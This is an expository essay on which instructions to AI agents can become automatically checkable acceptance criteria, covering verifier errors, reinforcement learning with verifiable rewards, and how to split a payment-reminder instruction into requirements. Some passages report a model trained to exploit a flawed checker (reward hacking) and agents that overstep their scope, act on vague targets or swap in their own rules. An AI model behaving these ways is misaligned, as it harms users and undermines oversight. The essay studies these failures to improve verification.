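# Which human instructions can be turned into automatically checkable acceptance criteria

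## What it means for an instruction to be checkable

AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks over many steps, such as editing files, querying databases and sending messages. People direct them in ordinary language. An instruction is checkable to the extent that a procedure can decide, without human review, whether the resulting work is acceptable. A program can check almost everything about "sort this table by date", but for "write a moving speech for my sister's wedding" it can check little more than the word count and whether the sister's name appears.

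### From intent to verifier

A person's *intent* is what they want, including what they did not say or have not yet realised. The instruction is the part they put into words. It states or implies several *requirements*, each a separate condition that the work must meet. A requirement becomes an *acceptance criterion* once someone words it so that a reader of the finished work could mark it as met or not met. A *verifier* is any procedure that does this marking without a person deciding the case. It may be a proof checker, another model or an ordinary deterministic program. An *executable check* is a verifier of this last kind, such as a test or a database query.

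Meaning can be lost at every step of this chain. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and illustrates it with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Both results fit the request, but the person who wrote it had only one in mind, so the meaning was lost before anyone started work. A human colleague would ask which was intended, or would know from context. Lahiri argues that a language model falls back on statistical patterns in its training data, and typically keeps one copy of each number.

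A list of requirements can also omit something the person wanted but didn't state. The instruction in Lahiri's example doesn't mention order, but a person who got back 4, 1, 3, 2 might well be annoyed. Someone who writes the requirements from the instruction's wording alone will leave out the one about order.

The wording of a criterion can also be wrong. Lahiri discusses a specification (a precise statement, in a formal or programming language, of what counts as correct) that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required that an element appear in the result only if it was in both lists, and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong. But an empty result satisfies it for any two lists, because it excludes unshared elements without requiring the shared ones to be included. An automated test of the specification revealed the flaw, and replacing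 "only if" with "if and only if" fixed it.

A program can misapply even a well-worded criterion. The answers "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a checker that compares strings of characters may reject one of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. Given mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer, the strictest configuration accepted 53.8% and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

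As a simple sanity check, *UI-Mate* (2026), a project on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires every task for this kind of training to have a verifier that fails the starting state and passes a finished reference state. This catches verifiers that pass everything or nothing, but not much else. For example, a verifier for duplicate removal that only tests whether the list got shorter would meet the requirement, but it would also pass an agent that deleted the whole list. The project therefore treats whether the verifier captures the instruction as a separate question for a later stage.

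### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier can pass work that does not meet the intent (a *false acceptance*) or fail work that does (a *false rejection*). The table gives all four combinations, with invented counts for 100 pieces of work. Of these, 80 meet the intent, and the verifier wrongly fails 10% of them and wrongly passes 25% of the other 20.

| | Work meets the intent | Work does not meet the intent |
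|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes it | Correct acceptance: 72 | False acceptance: 5 |
| Verifier fails it | False rejection: 8 | Correct rejection: 15 |

The verifier passes 77 pieces, of which 5, or about 6%, are bad. If the same verifier checks a harder batch, in which only 40 of the 100 pieces meet the intent, it passes 36 good pieces and 15 bad ones, so 29% of what it passes is bad. How far to trust a pass therefore depends on the quality of the incoming work as well as the verifier's error rates.

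Verifiers differ greatly in the kinds of errors they make. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. False rejections tend to be noticed because people whose good work is marked as failed have a reason to complain. False acceptances are harder to notice because they look like success until they cause problems.

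Both errors are defined relative to the intent, not the written criterion. A check can work exactly as its programmer meant and still produce false acceptances, as the specification that allowed the empty list did. The *unchecked remainder* is the part of the intent that no verifier in use covers.

Lahiri calls a specification *incomplete* if it allows false acceptance and *unsound* if it causes false rejection. Barr, Harman and colleagues use the words the other way round in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of how testers decide whether output is right. They call a procedure sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Anyone reading both literatures should check which convention a paper uses.

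### Why the question matters now

Agents produce work faster than people can review it, and the best measurements of this come from programming, where developers submit code changes for approval in bundles called *pull requests*. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI tools. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks and projects that firms closed, did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and they could rule out a gain of more than 12%. They attribute the gap to code review, which took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

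The economists have since updated the paper. By the account of Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the November version has pull requests up 35.7%, the time from submission to approval up 56.1% and resolved tasks up 13.7%, a gain that the economists themselves call borderline. So there may be some real increase in output after all, but the queue is still there. A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders points the same way: Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and that 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.)

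The evidence that people have given up reviewing is weaker than it looks. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. But within the same projects, agents' pull requests went unreviewed slightly less often than humans', at 28.9% against 34.5%. The reviewers did differ, with humans alone handling 8% of the agents' reviewed pull requests and 25% of the humans'. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that among agents' pull requests merged into the main program, the share without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. They also warn that the comparison can flip depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an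 independent reviewer. The safest reading is that people still review agents' work but human review has become the scarce resource, which is reason enough to want verifiers that can take over part of it.

Checkability also matters for training, because developers now use verifiers to shape models as well as to accept their work. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model produces several responses to a task, and a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, typically by comparing an answer with a key or running a program against tests. The training algorithm then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. Tülu 3, a published training recipe, introduced the term, and the model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. Gupta and Joshi write that the approach is attractive because the reward is inexpensive and needs no human labels, and because many researchers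 assumed that models would find it hard to game.

That assumption holds up only for some errors. If a verifier errs at random, regardless of what the response contains, its mistakes mostly dilute the lesson. The useful signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - (\text{false acceptance rate}) - (\text{false rejection rate}),$$

which for the verifier in the table is 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.65. Learning slows, and it stops altogether at J = 0. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted a flaw in a checker for arithmetic tasks, so that wrong responses earned the reward if they contained a "python" trigger. After training, the model got 0.6% of the tasks right, against 85.6% with a clean checker. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, characterise mathematically when reward rises while correctness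 falls, and show that what developers can observe during such training is in general not enough to detect the errors that the verifier accepts. Their remedy needs extra information from outside, in the form of audits of correctness.

The AI researcher Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that hand-written programs easily automate what people can *specify*, while neural networks easily automate what people can *verify*. Writing a program requires someone to know the steps, but training can search for a method that nobody knows how to write, provided that an automatic process can score each attempt. It must also be possible to restart the task and practical to attempt it many times. Karpathy thinks this explains why models improve quickly at mathematics and code and more slowly at creative or strategic work. The contrast is useful but a little too simple, because a person usually has to specify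 the scoring process. Much of the old difficulty therefore remains, since people must write down what counts as having done the task even if they no longer need to write down how to do it.

### Three traditions of research

Formal specification is the branch of computer science concerned with stating in mathematical or programming language what a program should do. Lahiri separates the specification, which describes the correct behaviour, from verification, which establishes that the code behaves that way. Classical work takes the specification as given and tries to verify the code against it, with methods ranging from tests on a few inputs to proofs that cover every input. Lahiri complains that people lack specifications, and that verification tools go unused without them. He wants language models to translate informal intent into specifications, and thinks the main obstacle is judging the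 result, because only the user can say whether a specification is right.

Test oracle research assumes a program that runs and some inputs to try, and looks for ways to judge whether each output is right. Whatever the tester relies on for that judgement is called the *test oracle*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that recognises leap years. A tester who enters 1900 and gets "false" needs to know that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Most real programs have no such rule to look up. Barr and colleagues survey the partial substitutes testers use, and name the human as the last resort when none of them is adequate. Language models now write oracles, or act as oracles by judging the output directly. Mughal and Bilal found that just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed used no specification to judge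 outputs, and they recommend asking of any such oracle's verdict what one could point to in its defence if somebody challenged it.

Reward modelling does without a written standard. It assumes that people can choose between two outputs, and tries to predict their choices with a score. It relies on comparisons because, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains, people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as politeness or tone are hard to pin down as a single correct answer. A model trained on many such choices, called a *reward model*, then scores new work. It can assess qualities that specifications and tests don't cover, but it contains no criteria that anyone could read, so Mughal and Bilal's question about a challenged verdict is hard to answer here.

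### An example instruction

Suppose that the owner of a small business gives an agent this instruction:

> "Remove the duplicates from our customer list, then send a short, friendly reminder to everyone with an overdue invoice, so that they pay without feeling pressed."

Some parts of it lend themselves to automatic checking much better than others.

To turn such an instruction into checks, someone first has to split it into requirements, including those the owner left unsaid, and decide which of them a machine can check. They write the strictest check possible for each requirement that has an exact answer, and look for indirect evidence where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Requirements that call for judgement need a *rubric*, a list of criteria in ordinary language, and usually a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether the work meets each one. If people recognise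 good work but cannot put the standard into words, a reward model may learn it from their choices. All these checks need testing before anyone relies on them. After testing, it makes sense to estimate how much of the owner's intent the checks cover and arrange human oversight for the rest.

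## Splitting an instruction into requirements, including the unstated ones

A language model can split an instruction into requirements. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether agents have completed tasks on phones and computers. Before the system looks for evidence, a model turns the instruction into a list of requirements. The rules in that model's prompt would work just as well for a person.

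### Rules for splitting

Each requirement should state one checkable fact. A request to create a note called "Shopping" with the text "milk" becomes three requirements: the note exists, it has that name, and it contains that text. How finely to split is partly a matter of taste, but *Take It From Here* (2026), a test of agents that take over software projects, helpfully treats two conditions as separate requirements if one could change while the other stayed the same.

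Requirements should describe the end state, not the steps. "The brightness is at its maximum" belongs on the list, but "the agent opened the settings" does not, because an agent that raised the brightness another way has done nothing wrong. Steps are also hard to verify afterwards. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to run the linter (a program that flags suspicious code), which leaves nothing in the finished files to show whether the agent obeyed. Sometimes a person does care how the task is done, for instance because they don't want an agent reading private messages, and that restriction belongs on the list too.

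A stated quantity is an exact requirement, so "Take one video" calls for exactly one new video. In one of VeriCUA's test cases, the agent recorded three clips. Two rival checkers passed the work, but VeriCUA rejected it after checking the phone's media store.

Finally, the model marks each requirement as hard (essential) or soft (minor), and work succeeds only if it meets every hard one. Marking too many requirements as hard causes more good work to be rejected. If a verifier has an independent 3% chance of wrongly failing each requirement that the work meets, faultless work with ten hard requirements passes only about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). Sun and colleagues found that the more hard requirements a task had, the smaller the share of successful work their system recognised.

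Most of this is old craft. Requirements engineers, whose job is to establish what a system must do before anyone builds it, have several devices for forcing vague wishes into a checkable form:

- A *fit criterion*, from Suzanne and James Robertson's Volere method, attaches a measurement to each requirement. "The site is fast" becomes "95% of pages load within two seconds".
- A *Given-When-Then* scenario, which Dan North popularised, names a starting situation, an event and the expected result. Given a customer who paid this morning, when the agent sends the reminders, then that customer receives none.
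- A controlled sentence template, such as those that Alistair Mavin and colleagues developed at Rolls-Royce, leaves slots for the writer to fill: "If [condition], then the [system] shall [response]."

Trying to measure an adjective in an instruction shows whether it is too vague to check. People can find missing conditions by writing scenarios or filling in templates. For example, someone filling in the "given" part of a scenario about payment reminders will eventually think of customers who have just paid.

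VeriCUA inspects the application before writing the list of requirements, which gives it information a template cannot supply. A user who asks to save a note doesn't say where the app keeps its notes, and a model that guesses may require a file in a folder that doesn't exist. Sun and colleagues therefore let the model use what it finds to interpret the request and locate evidence, but not to add conditions. The model can look for the note in the app's notes folder, but it can't require the note to be there, because a note saved somewhere else may still satisfy the request.

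It is also useful to record where each requirement came from. *RepoMAS* (2026), a project on tasks whose requirements emerge gradually, labels them explicit, implicit or latent. An *explicit* requirement is stated in the request. An *implicit* one follows directly from the request or from a standard condition of the field. A *latent* one becomes apparent only when someone connects evidence specific to the task, such as a file or a test result, and the person labelling it must write down that evidence. The label depends on the evidence, not on when someone noticed the requirement, so an obvious requirement discovered late is still implicit.

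Agents need help most with unstated requirements. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent rewriting an old program kept the rules written as explicit validations but dropped rules that sat in optional parameters and configuration values, including one that stopped users from deleting the system's default codes. The case study recommends writing out such restrictions instead of trusting the agent to infer them.

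### The owner's instruction, split

Here is one reasonable result for the instruction about duplicates and reminders. The last column uses the three labels from *RepoMAS*.

| | Requirement | Weight | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No customer is on the list more than once | Essential | Explicit: "remove the duplicates" |
| 2 | Every customer who was on the list is still on it | Essential | Implicit: a duplicate is an extra copy |
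| 3 | Each remaining record has the customer's current contact details and all their invoices | Essential | Latent: the accounts link invoices to individual records, including the copies |
| 4 | Every customer with an overdue invoice has received a reminder | Essential | Explicit: "everyone with an overdue invoice" |
| 5 | Nobody else has received one, and in particular nobody who has already paid | Essential | Implicit: a reminder makes sense only for money still owed |
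| 6 | No customer has received more than one reminder | Essential | Explicit: "a" reminder |
| 7 | Each reminder names the right invoice and amount and explains how to pay | Essential | Implicit: "so that they pay" |
| 8 | The reminder is short | Minor | Explicit |
| 9 | The reminder is friendly | Essential | Explicit |
| 10 | The customers do not feel pressed | Essential | Explicit |
| 11 | The customers pay | Essential | Explicit: it is the purpose of the message |

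The requirements omit the word "then" because it sets the order of the steps rather than the result. The owner presumably wants the duplicates removed first so that nobody listed twice gets two reminders, and requirement 6 states that result directly. An agent that sent the reminders first would still satisfy requirement 6 if it grouped them correctly by customer.

Four of the eleven requirements are unstated, and missing them can cause some of the most embarrassing failures. An agent could satisfy every explicit requirement for the customer list by deleting both copies of each duplicated customer. It could also demand payment from people who paid yesterday if it relies on accounts that lag a day behind the bank. The bank statement is a place to look, like the folder in VeriCUA's example, so consulting it is not itself a requirement.

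The weights are debatable because someone has to decide what the owner would reject. A reminder that runs a sentence too long is probably tolerable, but a rude one isn't. A list like this also doesn't define "overdue" or "the same customer", and two people could split the instruction differently without either being wrong.

A list of requirements can be tested for completeness by giving it to someone who knows nothing else about the task. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) do this with software in *AfterVibe*. A model reads a finished coding session and writes down the intent, the essential design decisions, the required behaviour and the *undiscoverable facts*, meaning names, thresholds and rules that nobody could learn from the project itself. A second agent, which hasn't seen the session, then rebuilds the change from this document alone. In one case the developer's own summary was clear and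 accurate, but the rebuild from it met only three of twelve conditions because the summary left out distinctions such as the one between a failed read and a failed deletion. The rebuild from the longer document met all twelve. Across 72 projects at a company, rebuilds from such documents averaged 5.06 points out of 6, and 5.74 after revision. The method needs a finished piece of work to compare against, so it can't show that a list written in advance is complete. But it is useful at any stage to ask what a capable stranger would get wrong with only the list.

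### How much first instructions leave out

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real exchanges between developers and coding agents. The sessions averaged 17 user messages. Annotators found that 56% of the first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. They judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

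For that second figure, the annotators asked whether the agent could have inferred a requirement from everything in the session up to that point, including error messages and the results of its own work. The figure therefore doesn't show that a careful reader could have written down half of the missing requirements at the start. The other half presumably had to come from the user, because nothing available to the agent pointed to them.

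Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called TiGanEval to measure how well agents fill such gaps. They distinguish the *stated* requirements in the instruction, the *inferred* requirements that the agent works out, and the *true* requirements that the task imposes, whether or not the user knows about them. Their running example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks for a module that retries the payment. But the logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction charges customers twice. The user would have objected to double charges, but didn't know enough to mention them.

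TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements that a program can check. An agent can discover every requirement by reading the files or records, or by running experiments. Each task has a full instruction and a partial one. The partial instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. An agent working from a partial instruction may submit up to four times. After a failed submission, a simulated user reports a consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, without naming the requirement behind it.

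Eight of the twelve models tested did well with full instructions, meeting all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks. With partial instructions, the same eight succeeded on the first submission in only 3% to 28% of tasks, a drop of 53 to 67 percentage points for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64% to 11%. Feedback helped some models considerably, with Kimi K3 rising from 22% to 59% over four submissions, but none got back to its full-instruction score. Making the agents write a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models that tried it.

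Agents failed mostly because they didn't use evidence. In an audit of 100 failed attempts, 25% of agents replaced a documented project rule with their own, and 21% ran something that displayed the violation but never fixed it. Agents also tended to fix the reported symptom but not its cause. 40% of the requirements that the user had reported as violated were still unmet two submissions later.

The loss is this large partly because the benchmark hides at least three of five requirements every time and counts only meeting all five as success. Measured by the share of requirements met, the loss is 23 to 43 points. The tests also included no Claude model and nothing from the GPT-6 family. I would treat 53 to 67 points as the loss when a model that could otherwise do the job gets a badly incomplete instruction, not as the typical loss from an incomplete one.

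A gentler experiment supports that reading. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, sorted the contents of 718 opening prompts, also from SWE-chat. In 88% the user had stated a problem or requested a feature and added little or nothing else, against 7% of the problem descriptions in two standard coding benchmarks. Only about 5% of users said what the correct behaviour would be or why they wanted the change. When the team rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match these habits, seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer on average. The models had more to go on than in TiGanEval, since the main problem always stayed in the prompt. (None of the seven was a frontier model, so stronger ones might lose less.)

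The team got a more useful finding by removing one kind of information at a time for four of the models. Removing the desired behaviour from a request to fix a bug lowered scores by about 8 points. Removing the reason for a new feature lowered them by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was clear for only one model. Removing the steps to reproduce a bug or the details of the user's computer made no measurable difference, and neither did casual wording. By this standard the owner's instruction is good, because it ends with a purpose, and requirements 7, 10 and 11 all come from that clause.

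### Asking before acting

If someone knows the missing information, the obvious remedy is to ask them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks derived from freelance software jobs on Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and may question a simulated client without limit. It then builds the software without further help, and succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

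The team tested two models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking any questions, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% when given the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. Asking questions therefore closed more than half of the gap between the results with incomplete and complete requirements, but both models still failed at least a quarter of the tasks when given complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main comparison, passed 67% after asking questions.

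These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated client knows every requirement, never loses patience, and has a second model checking its replies for accuracy. The selection also left out design work that is hard to judge objectively. Even so, when agents later described the requirements that the client had fully explained, they got 3% to 6% of them wrong, depending on the model.

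A good question is specific enough for a person to answer quickly. TiCoder, which a 2022 paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, introduced, finds such questions by looking for disagreement among possible solutions. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the request, and several tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
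2. The system runs every test on every candidate and records which ones pass.
3. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
4. It shows that test to the user, who answers that the output is right, wrong or undefined (the request doesn't cover such an input). In one version the user also corrects a wrong output.
5. It discards the candidates that contradict the answer.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it runs out of tests or reaches a set number of questions.
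7. It returns the approved tests and the surviving candidates, with those that pass the most tests at the top.

The score behind step 3 is

$$s = \frac{\min(p, f)}{\max(p, f)},$$

where *p* candidates pass the test and *f* fail it. If ten candidates split five against five, the score is 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. A split of nine against one scores 1/9. A test that all ten pass scores 0, because the most likely answer would eliminate nothing.

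For the customer list, candidate programs might differ in how they handle two records with the same email address, one for "Anna Berg" and one for "A. Berg". The owner would see both records and say whether to keep only one. That takes a few seconds, whereas hardly anyone could write a definition of "duplicate" on request. Each answer also becomes an acceptance criterion, a test that the finished work must pass.

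Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 programmers. Most were in academia, according to the study's own list, though co-author Lahiri later called them professional developers. Each worked on three short tasks, with a different assistant for each, and had to say which of the model's five suggested programs was correct, if any. Four of the five were faulty. Participants got 40% right when the assistant asked no questions and 84% when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. When they had to supply the output themselves, they got 64%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Participants reported less mental effort with both kinds of question and took no longer.

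One task shows why supplying an answer is harder than confirming one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone agreed when shown the list 1, 2, 4, 6 and the answer 0, but half said 3 when asked for the answer. However, people who agree with a correct answer might also have agreed with a wrong one, and a single wrong answer eliminates every correct program.

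In a larger test, the benchmark's reference solution answered questions in place of the user and never made a mistake. One right-or-wrong question raised the share of short Python problems that GPT-4 solved from 67% to 82%, and four more questions added only about 2 percentage points. The models are old and the simulated user is ideal, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures. But the pattern makes sense, because the first question separates the candidates best.

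TiCoder can miss unstated requirements because it asks only about points where its candidates differ. If every candidate fails to account for customers who have already paid, a test about those customers scores 0 and TiCoder never asks about them. Asking also fails when the user doesn't know the answer, as in TiGanEval, where the user can report only what they have understood so far. It is therefore better to ask the user about preferences and look up facts such as who has paid.

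In practice many agents do neither. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 routine operations on software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code, with 32 versions of each instruction. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without asking permission. Across five combinations of agent and model, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted.

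Unclear targets caused most of the harm. When the target was uniquely named, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". The potential damage hardly affected whether agents went ahead. How often they asked a question depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek V4 in under 2%. It also depended on the surrounding software, since one OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own coding tool as in another. These were mostly small models, and newer ones may be more careful. The owner's simplest precaution is to name the exact list, particularly if the business keeps separate lists for invoices and its newsletter.

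### Requirements that nobody wanted

A list can also include too many requirements. Someone splitting the owner's instruction might add helpful-sounding ones, such as that phone numbers should follow one format, that inactive customers should be removed, or that the reminder should offer a discount for prompt payment. An agent given this list before starting may delete customers or offer discounts without permission, and a verifier given it afterwards will reject good work for lacking a discount.

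Agents already tend to do more than they are asked. Ji and colleagues found that even when the instructions named a unique target, 31% of the runs in which an agent acted went beyond the necessary scope. Sun and colleagues therefore forbid their model to add settings or tidying-up that the instruction never mentions. For example, a requirement that a photo exists must not become a requirement that it is in a particular folder. The scoring in *Take It From Here* penalises extra requirements as well as missing ones.

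This strictness is in tension with the findings of TiGanEval, where agents failed because they inferred too little. The difference is partly due to the task. VeriCUA grades finished work, and its developers measure its success by agreement with existing graders and human labels, which favours a close reading of the instruction. An agent handling payments has to consider what the person giving the instruction overlooked.

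The table's evidence column offers a way to satisfy both. An inferred requirement may stay if someone can point to the words or the record that support it, and if the owner would plausibly reject work that violated it. The rule about customers who have already paid clearly meets these conditions. The discount has no support and should go. A backup of the customer list before any deletion is less clear, because the owner didn't ask for one but would badly miss it if the agent merged the wrong records. In cases like that, the agent should ask the owner one short question, especially before doing something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

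## Deciding whether a requirement can be checked at all

A list of requirements usually mixes conditions that a program can confirm quickly with conditions that nobody could confirm. Five questions help to separate them, and asking them in order saves work. People must agree on what success would be before anyone can look for evidence of it, and estimating the resources a check needs is useful only if some amount of evidence could complete it. The question about rewards comes last because it matters only if the check will also be used to train a model.

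### Is there a settled right answer?

Two people may mark the same work differently because one lacks a fact or because their tastes differ. More information will settle a disagreement about facts but not one about taste. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses this distinction as the basis for a theory of what models can reliably do.

The theory describes a task by its input *X*, which is everything the model sees, and its target output *Y*. The entropy *H(Y)* measures how uncertain the output is before anyone looks at the input. Its unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information *I(X;Y)* is the number of those bits that the input settles. Majumdar calls the ratio of the two the *reliability ceiling*:

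$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

A model can't know more about the target than its input reveals, so no model exceeds the ceiling, however large it is. The shortfall has two parts:

$$1 - R^* = \text{resolvable gap} + \text{subjective gap}$$

A gap is resolvable if someone could supply the missing information, such as the contents of a database. It is subjective if nobody could specify a fixed answer even in principle, as with aesthetic judgements.

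Suppose a message to a customer could take eight forms, all equally likely before anyone reads the instruction. The forms differ in three yes-or-no choices, so *H(Y)* is 3 bits. The instruction settles whether the message is a reminder or a final demand, and the company's style guide settles whether it uses first names. Whether it ends with a joke is a matter of taste. With the instruction alone, the ceiling *R\** is 1/3, and each gap is also 1/3. Giving the model the style guide raises *R\** to 2/3. More context can't raise it further, because Majumdar proves that the total increase from extra context can't exceed the resolvable gap.

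Majumdar sorts tasks by these gaps. A *fully verifiable* task, such as arithmetic or code that comes with a complete specification, has neither gap. An *ideally verifiable* task has only a resolvable gap, which enough context would close. One example is medical diagnosis, where doctors can order more tests. An *unverifiable* task, such as creative writing, has a subjective gap, and Majumdar advises leaving the subjective part to a human evaluator.

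A requirement can seem uncheckable when it only lacks context. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (Xue, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that turns regulations into test cases. The system first screens each rule against five conditions: the rule is complete, every element in it has a definite value, someone can carry out the action, someone can observe the result, and no other rule conflicts with it. One stock exchange rule, which allows a certain type of bond order only during the "core bond trading session", failed because that phrase has no definite value. Presumably anyone who looks up the session's hours can test the rule.

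The theory doesn't work well for an instruction like "name any prime number above 100", even though a computer can instantly check any three-digit answer. Suppose the target is one of the 143 three-digit primes, picked at random. The instruction doesn't indicate which one, so *I(X;Y)* and *R\** are both 0. No missing document would reveal the choice either, which seems to make the whole gap subjective and the task unverifiable.

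Majumdar discusses the same difficulty for code, where many different programs satisfy one specification. The reply is that the classes concern *functional equivalence*: if all programs that pass the tests count as the same output, the ceiling is 1 again. By that reasoning, all primes above 100 are one answer. This rescues the classification, but at a price. Someone needs a test in order to say which outputs are equivalent, so calculating *R\** can't reveal whether a test exists. Majumdar also concedes that nobody can observe *R\** directly. (As indirect evidence, Majumdar points out that the top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while those on mathematics benchmarks levelled off close to it. But flaws in how people grade writing could produce the same pattern.)

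A checkable requirement has a settled line between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, even if thousands of outputs are acceptable. When people disagree about where the line is, they may be missing information or they may have different tastes. A simple way to tell is to have two people mark the same ten samples separately, share what they know, and mark them again. If they now agree, the requirement needed more context. If they still disagree, it probably contains a matter of taste.

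A requirement that is a matter of taste may still be easy to check. *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes internal properties, which depend on human judgement, from external ones, which depend on facts about the world, and treats the internal ones as easier to verify. A business owner can say in ten seconds whether a message sounds friendly to them, whereas confirming a factual claim in it might take a week.

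That works only for judgements that people can make. *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, an essay on how far people can rely on checking the work of AI, gives the example of a mathematical proof that a particular fridge best serves the author's own long-term values. The author doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them, and so could not verify it. There may be a right answer in such a case, but no one can check whether a given answer is correct.

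### Does the evidence exist, and can the verifier see it?

*Benchmarking real work* points out that a task can be hard to evaluate because the goal is unclear, or because nobody can easily tell whether a clear goal was achieved. For example, it is clear enough what it means for customers not to feel pressed by a payment reminder, but a verifier can't observe how they feel. It can only gather indirect evidence by reading the message, counting complaints or surveying customers. Few people will fill in a survey about an invoice, and some who do will be too polite to say they felt pressed. Such evidence is better at revealing failure than success. A message that threatens legal action has almost certainly made someone feel pressed, but a mild message that draws no response is only weak evidence that nobody did.

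Some requirements depend on evidence that doesn't exist when the work is done. When an agent sends the payment reminders, nobody knows who will pay. The owner can check the bank account a month later, which is too late to decide whether to send the reminders but helps decide whether to reuse their wording. A requirement about a later outcome therefore needs an indirect check before the work goes out and a direct one once the result is known.

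Even the later check of the bank statement shows only that a customer paid, not whether the reminder was the reason, since some customers would have paid that week anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, the owner would have to withhold it from some customers at random and compare the two groups. That would give the average effect but wouldn't show whether the reminder worked on any particular customer.

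Some actions, such as running a linter or reading a message, leave no trace in the finished work. A restriction on reading private messages can therefore be checked only if a log records what the agent opens, starting before the work begins. The mail system should produce this log, because a report from the agent would itself need to be checked.

Requirements that something did *not* happen are especially hard to check because they need a complete record. If an agent can send both emails and text messages, its folder of sent emails can show that every customer with an overdue invoice received a reminder, but not that nobody else did. The simplest fix is often to restrict the agent to one channel that keeps a full record.

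Finally, the evidence may exist where the verifier can't reach it. Only the bank's records show for certain who paid this morning, and an owner might reasonably refuse to connect a checking program to the company's account. The owner should at least know that this choice leaves the requirement unchecked.

### Can a finite amount of evidence settle it?

A program can check a list of 4,000 customer names for duplicates because it can read the whole list. Checking is harder for something that keeps running, such as an agent that handles complaints, or a program that must treat every future input correctly. Any record of its behaviour covers only what it has done so far, but the requirement also applies to what it does later.

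The standard way to think about this comes from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). The two computer scientists treat a program's run as an endless sequence of states, in which a program that has stopped simply repeats its last state. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, there is an identifiable point at which the violation occurs, and nothing that follows can repair it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. No partial run can violate it, because the good thing may still come. In symbols, a property *P* is the set of runs that satisfy it, and

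$$\text{safety:}\quad \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\, \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P \qquad\qquad \text{liveness:}\quad \forall \alpha\, \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

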